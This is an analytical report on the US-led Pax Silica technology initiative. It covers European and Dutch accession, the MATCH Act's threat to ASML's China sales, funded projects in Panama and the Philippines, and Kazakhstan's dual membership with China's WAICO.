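The EU attended the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025 as a guest. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* could not establish whether Washington had excluded the EU, Brussels had refused to join, or both. At the time, Helberg spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU, particularly over software and AI. Julia Hess, a semiconductor and AI researcher, thought the United States was pressing the EU to relax its rules to qualify. Later events only partly support this view, since the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but joined Pax Silica without repealing the law.

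By June 2026 the European critics were mainly worried about dependence. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, they argue that signing ties Europe to an AI stack and a system of export controls that Washington defines, in return for a place in a group that Washington created and leads. The same article reports that France had called the pact "colonisation".

The critics' best evidence came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Euronews (2026) wrote that this confirmed an old European fear that the Americans could shut off their most powerful technology at a moment's notice. Four days later, two Dutch members of parliament argued in *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026) that access to a strategic technology must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions. They asked the Dutch government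 to work with European partners on the computing infrastructure, research and talent needed to develop leading models in Europe.

Members of parliament later asked the Dutch government whether users had lost access purely because of an American decision, with no European say and no way to appeal. State secretary Aerdts answered yes and added that all users had lost access (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, 2026).

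Supporters of joining replied that Europe would have no more control if it stayed out, because it makes too few of the chips that matter and the supply chain for them runs through the United States and East Asia. The Next Web summarizes their view as being that the realistic form of sovereignty is to shape the rules from inside. The European Commission also said that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". It presented Pax Silica as a complement to its Chips Act 2.0, a recent proposal to make Europe's semiconductor supply more resilient.

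Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, welcomed the accession in a post that Brussels Report reproduced. He also promised secure supply chains, but added "More power to private industry", which the Commission had not listed among the benefits.

The supporters have the better argument on minerals and chips, where Europe needs more suppliers whatever it thinks of the US government. The critics are more convincing on AI models. A participating government cannot influence an order that the Commerce Department issues in one evening, and the June order made no exception even for Japan or the United Kingdom, which had helped to found Pax Silica.

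The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not include the EU's reservations about export controls, investment screening and its freedom to regulate. These reservations limit what the Commission may concede on the EU's behalf, but they do not bind Washington. In practice, they matter mainly because a member state could cite them if the Commission later agreed to tighter controls under American pressure.

### Why the Netherlands waited

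For the Netherlands, the freedom to set its own export rules is worth billions of euros a year. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It is the only supplier of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and has never shipped one to China. But it sells China many of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which use a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The Dutch government restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023.

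The Netherlands was the only EU country to take part in its own right in the December 2025 launch, because of ASML, according to Bits&Chips' *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains*. The country still did not sign the Declaration. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* that the government had signalled early on that it intended to join but held off until the EU was on board. The quarrel over ASML may have been another reason for caution, but it was already well under way when the Dutch signed in June.

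Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, signed the Declaration in Washington and lobbied on the same trip against a bill that would restrict ASML's sales. The two governments had agreed to cooperate on chips, but their main disagreement about them remained unsettled. The Dutch government expected membership to strengthen supply chains from raw materials to finished products, and to bring more financing for AI and more high-tech jobs. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* described the signing as a big strategic win for the American initiative.

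### The MATCH Act

The bill is the MATCH Act, which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026. It would ban the export of all immersion DUV machines to China and further restrict the servicing of machines already there. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match the American restrictions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to goods that companies make abroad with American technology.

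China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or nearly €11 billion, according to the Dutch technology site IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full ban on servicing alone could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. If ASML obeyed an American ban, it might also face legal trouble in China, whose blocking rules are meant to stop companies from complying with foreign sanctions.

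Roger Dassen also argues that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this view, but Chinese stockpiling partly supports it. IO+ reports that the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore hurt them slowly and give Chinese toolmakers time to catch up.

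A servicing ban would work faster, because without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips Chinese factories produce would fall within 12 to 18 months. This helps explain why Congress wants to include servicing and why ASML fears such a ban.

The Dutch government shares the American aim of keeping sensitive technology from military users, but objects that a US bill would let another country's parliament decide what a Dutch company may sell. In May, Kroet (2026), in *US semiconductors bill risks harming ASML, Dutch trade minister says*, reported Sjoerdsma's worry about the bill's reach beyond American borders. In June he said that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable, and by November his ministry was calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The government would rather decide on export licences case by case and coordinate voluntarily with allies. Critics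 of the bill also say Washington is inconsistent because Nvidia may still sell some advanced AI chips to China.

The Dutch can cite the word "respective" in the Pax Silica Declaration, which lets each member keep its own export rules, but the declaration is non-binding and could not stop Congress from passing a law. Signing more statements would probably not help them either. Japan co-founded Pax Silica and signed both the AI Opportunity Statement and the San Francisco Declaration, yet the bill could still hit its equipment makers Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

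In early December the bill became less likely to pass in 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hoped to pass by the end of the year. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to argue against it in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, had said the week before that allies should agree export restrictions through consultation. Gallego still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, and a controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips had strengthened the case for restrictions. A delay would give the Dutch time to seek a narrower bill, but the pressure on ASML's Chinese business would probably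 continue.

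## Panama and the Philippines: money and projects

The AI Opportunity Statement has no budget, so its promises need outside funding. The most developed projects belong to Pax Silica and include a cargo-checking system in Panama and an industrial zone in the Philippines. Both countries are members of Pax Silica, but their signatures on the statement remain unconfirmed. The United States has also launched a manufacturing course and proposed a contribution to an investment fund.

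Before American public money is spent, officials propose a sum, Congress appropriates it by law, and a department awards it to a recipient. None of the large sums in the table had clearly been awarded or spent by late 2026.

| Project | Sum | Status in late 2026 | Closest promise in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Pass, Panama | Up to $50 million | Proposed, drawing on an existing appropriation; no confirmed award or spending by 17 November | Cooperation on supply chains in general |
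| New Clark City zone, Philippines | $40 billion to $70 billion | Forecast investment, neither appropriated nor spent | Minerals and chips |
| Foundry School | No confirmed figure | Launched in September; US support for foreign participants only planned | Skilled workers |
| Investment consortium, US share | $250 million | Proposed; no confirmed appropriation or spending | Minerals and energy |

### How Pax Pass would work

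Pax Pass, officially the Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project, is a planned computer system for checking AI-related cargo that passes through Panama. The funding notice, the State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), asks for three connected services. For a container of data-centre servers, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Customs data.** The system collects the shipper's mandatory customs filings and cargo manifest, along with optional documents such as invoices. AI software compares them and gives the shipment a risk score. If the manifest lists 40 servers and the invoice lists 400, customs officers get a warning.
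2. **Inspection images.** AI models examine X-rays and photographs for goods that do not match the declaration, unusual densities or wrong quantities. Shippers whose goods pass can enter a registry of trusted companies, and customs authorities can approve their later cargo in advance for a "Fast Lane".
3. **Custody record.** A cryptographically signed log records each step from the freight facility to the destination port.

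The signatures would reveal whether someone had altered an entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was made. If a trader lied about where a mineral came from, the false entry would be securely recorded. The images help detect false entries for manufactured goods, but an X-ray is unlikely to show which country refined metal came from.

Customs officers can open very few containers, so Troy Miller, a former acting head of US Customs and Border Protection, argued for automated checking in Biometric Update's *BigBear.ai deploys biometric cargo security system in Panama*. Miller now works for BigBear.ai, which sells such technology. The State Department also wants to offer partners an alternative to a rival's "insecure national transportation and logistics platform", presumably LOGINK, a Chinese state-backed system that shares shipping data.

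Helberg chose Panama after visiting in May, because its government was interested, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. About 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through the canal. Advanced chips are light and expensive and usually travel by air, so the canal matters more for minerals and heavy equipment. Panama hoped for broader benefits, and Panamá América's *Panamá oficializa su adhesión a Pax Silica* (2026) presented membership as a way to attract foreign investment and create specialised jobs.

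A wrong risk score could delay an honest company's goods or let a smuggler's through. Customs authorities would keep the legal power to decide, but Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) found no complete public rules for human review, corrections or appeals. One applicant asked what would happen if the company running the system also had a shipping business and could influence how its competitors were treated. The department replied that applicants must disclose such conflicts, and left the remedies to the terms of the award.

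### What happened to the $50 million

*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* reported that Helberg described the project in June as a $50 million aid package for Panama. Panama will get less than that, because the same sum also has to pay for a second phase in other countries, according to the State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants. Only American companies, non-profit organisations and universities may apply, so the money would go first to an American organisation, and Panama would receive software and training.

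The department planned to use money from the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. Congress had already financed the fund through the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor production, but the department still described the total as "pending availability of funds". On 12 August, eight days before applications closed, it announced that, working with Congress, it "seeks to commit" up to $50 million.

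Work was due to start on 30 September. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a recipient, a legal commitment of funds or any start of operations. It also reported that the official listing showed total funding of $0, but warned that neither the listing nor its own unsuccessful search proved that there was no money or no award. The $50 million is therefore best described as a proposed award from an existing appropriation.

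A private system with some of the same functions already existed. BigBear.ai and the Panamanian company Narval Group announced it in August 2025 for use on the roads, railways and warehouses that link Panama's two coasts. It checks drivers' identities, tracks vehicles and verifies container seals. By May 2026 a local logistics company, Panama Transshipment Group, had agreed to use it. When an applicant asked whether Pax Pass would build on this system, the State Department answered that the platform should connect to the many products that shippers and customs already use. Bureaucracy Times found no evidence that the department favoured BigBear.ai or that the company had applied.

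The second phase depends on the success of the first. The department does not plan another competition, so the winner in Panama would carry out both phases, and its early technical choices could spread to other countries. The 21 eligible economies include Indonesia, Taiwan, Turkey and Vietnam, which are not members of Pax Silica. Argentina, Chile, Germany and the Netherlands are members but are not on the list.

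### The zone at New Clark City

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026, and the State Department announced a 4,000-acre (1,600-hectare) "Economic Security Zone" there as the initiative's first infrastructure project. Finance Secretary Frederick Go told Manila Bulletin (2026) that the two governments had chosen New Clark City, a planned city in Tarlac province north of Manila, for the zone. The Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a state agency that redevelops former military bases, owns the land.

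The plans cover critical mineral processing, semiconductor production and other AI-related manufacturing. Refineries would let the Philippines sell a more valuable product than nickel ore. Its electronics factories mostly assemble, test and package chips made in other countries. More advanced packaging would be a fairly natural next step for them, whereas making chips would require much more capital, expertise and very pure water.

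The Lowy Institute sees an unusual opening for the Philippines because Chinese capital and technology are less entrenched there than in most of Southeast Asia. Philippine suppliers could more easily assure American defence companies that their products came from an allied supply chain.

Forecasts for the zone vary widely. *Pax Silica*, an article by the accounting firm PwC, forecasts $40 billion to $70 billion of investment and more than 130,000 jobs once the zone is complete. Estimates presented at a Philippine Senate hearing on 14 August were about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion over a decade, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. In July, the Philippine ambassador in Washington had forecast up to 300,000 jobs by 2027 (Oliquino, 2026, *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for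 Filipinos*).

The ambassador's date is very hard to believe. At the end of September, officials were still courting American, South Korean, Singaporean and Taiwanese investors, and the Philippines' wish list included Apple, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (Hilotin, 2026, *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list*). The billions are predictions of how much such companies might invest.

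### Whose law would apply

Early reports, such as Beltran's *Can a US-governed ‘Pax Silica’ hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?*, said the zone would operate under American common law. On 18 May, while Helberg was visiting the site, BCDA president Joshua Bingcang said Washington had asked for US law to apply in the zone and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippine government had refused both requests and that Philippine law would apply.

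A week later Helberg denied on X that the United States had sought immunity. He said his earlier remarks had been "taken out of context" and that Washington wanted legal certainty for investors. A State Department spokesperson later declined to address the difference between the two accounts.

Helberg's denial was clearer on immunity than on the choice of law. Investors can get legal certainty without removing a zone from its host country's jurisdiction. Abu Dhabi's financial district, for example, applies English common law to commercial disputes, but the Emirates created it through their own legislation. A contract could also send disputes to international arbitration. Diplomatic immunity, by contrast, would protect people from Philippine courts even if they harmed someone outside the business.

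The proposal was more sensitive because the area around Clark once held one of the largest American bases overseas, which the United States left in 1991. Analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) said the new hub would mark a symbolic return. Left-wing members of the Philippine Congress argued that special legal arrangements for foreigners could violate the constitution. Government agencies replied that the zone would remain under Philippine law and regulation, which largely met this objection.

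### Land, water and ownership

Farmers' groups opposed the zone from the start. Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas, a national peasant movement, called it a "massive sellout" that would speed up the conversion of farmland and displace farming and fishing communities. *Philippines’ Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral ‘plunder’* (Beltran, 2026) reports that critics accused the authorities of insincerity towards affected communities. The Aeta, an Indigenous people in the area, are among those who could lose land.

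*Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026), by the Philippine group Center for Environmental Concerns, makes the most detailed environmental case. It argues that the damage would extend far beyond the 4,000 acres, because the factories would need mines, power lines, water and places to put hazardous waste. Chip plants use ultrapure water and produce chemically contaminated wastewater, and data centres use large amounts of electricity. The group wants the government to assess all these effects together, over the project's whole life and across the country.

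Ceferino Rodolfo, an undersecretary at the trade department, replied that foreign companies would have to pay for the social costs of their projects without extra government subsidies. This principle is reasonable for pollution, which a company can pay to treat, but it works less well for water. If a factory and nearby farms need more water than the area has in a dry year, payment from the factory does not help the farms irrigate. The principle also does not specify who would pay for damage from a nickel mine on another island that sells to a refinery in the zone.

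Nobody can estimate the zone's water or power use well until the tenants are known, because a packaging plant needs far less of both than a large chip factory or data centre. This uncertainty supports the group's request for a broad assessment, but it also means the worst predictions may be based on factories that are never built.

*Pax Silica may bring billions, but not Filipino industries, IBON says* (Geronimo, 2026) reports that the research organisation IBON Foundation objects to foreign ownership of the industry, expecting enclaves that bring in billions without building Filipino companies. Finance secretary Go takes the opposite view, saying in a statement published by BCDA that membership would stop Philippine minerals from "simply supporting global industries from the margins".

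The job forecasts do not address IBON's criticism, since a wholly foreign-owned factory can employ thousands of Filipinos. The government could respond better by publishing terms on local suppliers, training or technology transfer. Officials told the Senate they expected technology transfer, but they had few investors to agree on terms with.

The dispute continued into the autumn. Opponents held large protests before the Southeast Asian leaders' summit in mid-November, which Donald Trump attended. Police used force against protesters, and Kapatid, a group that supports political prisoners, condemned mass arrests.

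### Foundry School

Foundry School has advanced further than the other projects, mainly because it is a lecture course, which is easier to organise than a refinery. Helberg announced in June that the State Department would sign a memorandum with Stanford University. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched the school on 3 September.

According to the Philippine Embassy in Washington (2026), founders and chief executives of manufacturing companies will teach Stanford's course on advanced manufacturing, which will have 17 sessions across eight American campuses. They will also visit Georgia Tech, one of the partner universities, to talk with students (Georgia Tech, 2026).

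Jamison (2026) explains in *Foundry School to Address Skilled Worker Gap in US Manufacturing* that the programme addresses an estimated need for 3.8 million skilled workers by 2033. Seventeen sessions can directly reach only a tiny fraction of that number, and company founders are better placed to teach future managers than to teach machine operators. The larger benefit would come if universities abroad adopted the curriculum, as Helberg hopes.

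For foreign partners, that is still a plan. The embassy welcomed the school as a chance to train Filipino workers, but all eight campuses are in the United States. The State Department intends to support participants from Pax Silica economies "working with Congress", a phrase it also uses for Pax Pass.

### The proposed $250 million

On 23 March 2026 Helberg announced that the United States planned to put $250 million into a consortium for energy and critical minerals, alongside SoftBank, Temasek and Mubadala. The next day he told an audience that the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz showed the danger of single points of failure, according to E&E News' *Trump, global investors launch mineral, energy consortium*.

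Two versions of the original Bloomberg report differ on the size of the consortium. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reports that the participants have up to $1 trillion in assets under management, while Transport Topics' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund* reports that the United States would seek up to $1 trillion in commitments. The difference is large because an investor with $300 billion in assets might put only a few hundred million into a mine. Neither version reports that anyone had committed $1 trillion.

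Three days later the State Department announced a Pax Silica Fund and said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million" in foreign aid to the fund, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. It found a Senate committee document asking for a strategy on Pax Silica, but that request provides no money.

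The $50 million for Panama may be part of the $250 million. The department said Pax Pass uses foreign assistance from the Pax Silica Fund, so adding the two sums could count some of the money twice.

### Promises without a project

The four projects cover only part of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. New Clark City and the consortium could help with minerals, as could a separate zone planned for Kazakhstan. Foundry School deals with skills. But the statement promised joint research and development in these areas, while the projects mostly involve construction, finance and teaching. Pax Pass fits the general aim of safer supply chains, though transport falls more clearly under the Pax Silica Declaration.

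None of the four would give startups better developer tools, bring them foreign venture capital or widen their access to compute and AI models. None is a joint export of the AI stack either, unless Pax Pass becomes one in its second phase. Signatories can pursue these promises through their own policies, but one outside Pax Silica that hoped for American help would have no obvious programme to join.

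### The criticism over delivery

Bean writes that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its choice of members. Bean had made some of these complaints in an article for ORF America soon after the December 2025 launch, arguing that officials had rushed the event and had no concrete projects or incentives to show. Bean recommended stable tariffs, the use of existing minerals partnerships and firm American commitments, such as a 20-year guarantee that the Defense Department would buy a new plant's output.

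The non-binding text is a problem mainly because factories and mines are long-term investments. Bean pointed out that such investments often take five to ten years, while the current administration had only about three left. A company needs reason to believe that the next president will still want its product. But a guaranteed buyer would do more for a Philippine nickel refinery than stronger wording in the Declaration.

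The charge that the initiative is unfocused also has some basis, since cargo software, a lecture course and an industrial zone have little in common except a place in the AI supply chain. Helberg replies that Pax Silica "remains very flexible" and that members can help shape it. He also wants tangible projects alongside the policy discussions. Despite the criticisms, Bean considers Pax Silica the best-placed initiative of its kind.

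Flexibility lets partners with different strengths work on different projects, which is a good answer to complaints about focus and membership but a weaker one to the complaint about results. After the June summit, Bean suggested that investment announcements, agreements to buy minerals, the start of construction or money from Congress would make the initiative credible by its first anniversary in December. In late September New Clark City was still looking for investors, and in mid-November the Panama project still had no confirmed contractor.

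A year should be enough time to choose a company for a pilot, though it is too short to judge an industrial zone. If the State Department makes the award, the recipient will have to track how many shipments the system screens, preclears and flags, measure conditions at the start, and evaluate the results at the end. Publishing those figures would let outsiders check whether cargo moves faster through Panama.

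## Kazakhstan and the draft letter telling signatories to choose

Kazakhstan signed both the AI Opportunity Statement and the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later it signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body led by China. Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed all three texts. In August, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning governments against joining both sides.

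Madiyev's ministry announced the two Washington signatures the same day in *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2026). Kazakhstan is the ninth government known to have signed the statement, after Italy and the seven named in the first official announcements and press reports.

### What Kazakhstan offers and wants

Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors that year, second only to Canada. Uranium matters to AI because data centres need a lot of electricity and nuclear plants can provide it. But American utilities bought all this fuel before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, so the trade doesn't depend on membership.

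The country also processes some of its minerals. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant makes nuclear fuel pellets and products from beryllium, tantalum and niobium, which electronics and aerospace companies use. Kazakhstan produces copper, titanium, silver, aluminium and zinc as well. It lies on the Middle Corridor, a trade route from Central Asia across the Caspian Sea to Europe.

The gallium and tungsten projects are still only plans. Eurasian Resources Group, a mining company, wants to build a plant that would produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, backed by a long-term supply agreement with Japan's Mitsubishi. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in some specialised chips. Fifteen tonnes is about 2% of world output, but it could keep a few Japanese factories running if China stopped exports. A separate project with American support would mine and refine tungsten, a very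 hard metal with industrial and military uses.

In return, Kazakhstan wants to become more than a supplier of raw materials. Madiyev said the two texts offered opportunities for investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets. The government hopes to process more minerals at home, make components for batteries and semiconductors, build data centres and train engineers, perhaps through joint programmes with foreign universities. The AI Opportunity Statement supports some of these aims in general terms, but it doesn't mention technology transfer or market access.

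### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it the first intergovernmental organisation of its kind.

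The founders agreed to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, explains that a council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The council can also admit observers and set up working groups. In early August the organisation was still settling its leadership.

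WAICO has three priorities. The first is to help developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to encourage them to build open-source software together. The third is to support the United Nations' work on AI.

The second priority comes closest to what the United States is attempting. If a ministry in Zambia wants software to read medical scans, WAICO could put it in touch with a developer, and China has far more AI companies than any other member. The 35 governments that signed the American statement are also partly looking for customers, and said they would explore exporting their AI stack to partner countries.

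António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and gave it some international standing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, and said AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Kazakhstan's president, also attended. He thanked China for its leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution.

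WAICO also has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. Governments normally create an organisation with a council and a headquarters by treaty, whereas neither text that Madiyev signed in Washington is binding. Kazakhstan has therefore made a firmer formal commitment to the Chinese initiative, but what that commitment requires is less clear. Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement does not mention data sharing, access to computing, public procurement or controlled technology, according to The Times of Central Asia.

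Technical standards, such as rules for how AI systems exchange data or how buyers test them for safety, may matter more than any of these. A country that writes its rules around Chinese products will find Chinese products easier to buy. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO's open membership will lead to real pluralism or to the gradual adoption of Chinese-led standards.

### Checking WAICO's members against the signatories

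Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37.

| Region | Founding members, 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Known signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement or members of Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
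| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | None |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | None |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | None |

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) gives 12 Asian founders instead of 13 because it counts Russia separately.

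Reuters called Kazakhstan the only country known to have joined both initiatives. Consistent with this, none of the other 36 WAICO members belongs to Pax Silica or is among the nine governments known to have signed the AI statement.

The comparison doesn't cover all of the statement's signatories, though. Even if every member of Pax Silica signed it in June, at least eight signatories outside the group remain unidentified, and one of them could also have joined WAICO. The State Department's official list would show whether any did. A second country in both groups is unlikely, since a reporter looking for overlaps would probably have noticed it.

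Some online lists also include Singapore as a member of WAICO, which is a mistake, or was at least premature. Singapore's digital minister told parliament on 9 September that the country had received an invitation and would consider it (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026). SESEC's list of the 37 members does not include Singapore.

A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that WAICO's members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. The true shares are closer to two fifths, and China alone has more than 40% of the members' combined population. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capabilities. Pax Silica has fewer countries, but they are home to most of the companies that make advanced chips.

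### What the State Department drafted

Reuters reported on the draft letter on 14 August, citing an internal document and an unnamed US official. The full report, which The Jerusalem Post carried, says the letter is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement and warns that Washington will exclude countries from its coalition if they also join China's.

The draft letter stated that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It said governments could not combine this commitment with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and should "choose deliberately". The letter did not name China or WAICO.

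The US official was more direct, telling Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". The official said it was hard to see how a government could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative China designed to promote a competing vision of AI.

The State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said it opposed turning trade and technology into political issues, and that doing so would "stifle global AI advances". It also urged Washington to stop sowing discord by asking countries to pick a side, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO*, an article from Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Russian-language Central Asian service.

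The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when Washington planned to send it or whether officials might change it first. But Yelgeldina wrote on a Kazakh news site, in *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives*, that the State Department had prepared the letter in June. That date is probably a mix-up with the date of the AI statement, because WAICO did not exist until mid-July.

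### Replies in August and September

The letter was still unsent in early September, according to Azattyq Asia, which described it as a signal from Washington. Kazakhstan's government had not commented publicly on it, and its embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters.

American officials may already have delivered the message in person. Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana at the end of August. Azattyq Asia cites a Cronos.Asia report that he expressed concern there about Kazakhstan's membership of two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The claim comes from a single outlet, and Kazakhstan's reply is unknown. But a private conversation would make sense, because it would put pressure on the one country known to be in both groups without lecturing the rest.

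Around the same time, Tokayev gave an indirect answer in an interview with Xinhua, China's state news agency, before a regional summit in Kyrgyzstan. He said that states should have fair access to modern technology and that Kazakhstan's approach on this was in tune with China's. He called joining WAICO a significant step towards an open and effective system of international cooperation. He probably would not have said this to Xinhua if he were preparing to leave the organisation.

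Singapore's minister was asked a broader question about how the country would position itself between Pax Silica and WAICO. The minister replied that governments join different initiatives for different purposes, and that one-to-one comparisons between them are "less meaningful" than a country's overall relationships. Singapore has a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. The minister added that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position on either group. Two months later Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight others, so it had evidently remained among Washington's closest partners despite weighing a Chinese invitation.

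Kazakhstan did not sign in San Francisco, but neither did any other member that joined Pax Silica after February.

### A commitment some addressees never made

The drafters based their argument on the Pax Silica Declaration but addressed the letter to all signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. As of August, at least ten of those 35 governments had not signed the Declaration. ITIF called the statement "separate" in its August timeline.

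Bahrain, for example, could join WAICO without breaking any promise in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, whose signatories share "a common commitment to the principles of trusted partnership" but do not agree to avoid other partnerships. Washington could not expel Bahrain from Pax Silica either, because Bahrain has not joined it. Under either text, American officials could at most refuse to admit Bahrain later.

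The list of addressees may also leave out some members of Pax Silica. The European Union is a member but probably did not sign the statement, so it would not receive a letter about its own commitment. An official who mainly wanted to enforce the Declaration would have written to the 25 members. The State Department may have used the longer list because it sees the other signatories as future members and wanted to tell them what joining would require. If so, the drafters should have said that in the letter.

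For actual members such as Kazakhstan, the question is what "commitment" means. Singapore, a founding member, had used nearly the same language in December, when MDDI (2025) called the text a "non-binding Pax Silica Declaration" that reflected a "shared commitment" to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. A government can pursue these aims while also belonging to a Chinese-led organisation. The Declaration's members prefer reliable suppliers and want to protect sensitive technology, but they did not promise to stay out of other groups.

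The United States does not need a legal argument to exclude anyone, however, because Pax Silica is a US initiative and Washington can decide whom to invite to a meeting or include in a project. Stanciuc sees the letter as an attempt to close the gap left by the non-binding text. That seems right, and it makes the letter more a new condition than a reminder of an old one. Governments that signed in June could fairly object that nobody had told them about the condition.

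The phrase about "duplicative initiatives" also doesn't justify making countries choose, because two organisations can do similar work without conflicting. Most countries belong to several that overlap, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration on AI alongside China. To justify a choice, American officials would need to show that WAICO requires something that Pax Silica forbids its members to do. The public descriptions of WAICO's founding agreement are too broad to show this.

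### The American case about trust

Washington still has reasonable grounds for concern. It wants to sell advanced chips and models to its partners without the technology reaching China, and it has to judge those partners before anything goes wrong, so membership of a Chinese-led AI organisation is relevant. Madiyev's ministry would be dealing with American suppliers on one project and Chinese officials on another, perhaps with the same engineers working on both.

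Broad membership also has a drawback for a group built on trust. If governments can join Pax Silica and every rival to it, an investor learns little from seeing a country on the list. This is presumably what the drafters meant by being part of everything. But Washington designed the Declaration to be easy to sign and celebrated each new member, so it is partly responsible for how little a signature means.

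Another worry is that China might put pressure on Kazakhstan in a crisis, for example by asking it to delay a shipment of gallium to Japan during a dispute. China has already restricted minerals to gain leverage over Washington. The danger is real, but it exists because China is Kazakhstan's neighbour and one of its leading trading partners. China would have much the same influence over Kazakhstan if WAICO had never existed.

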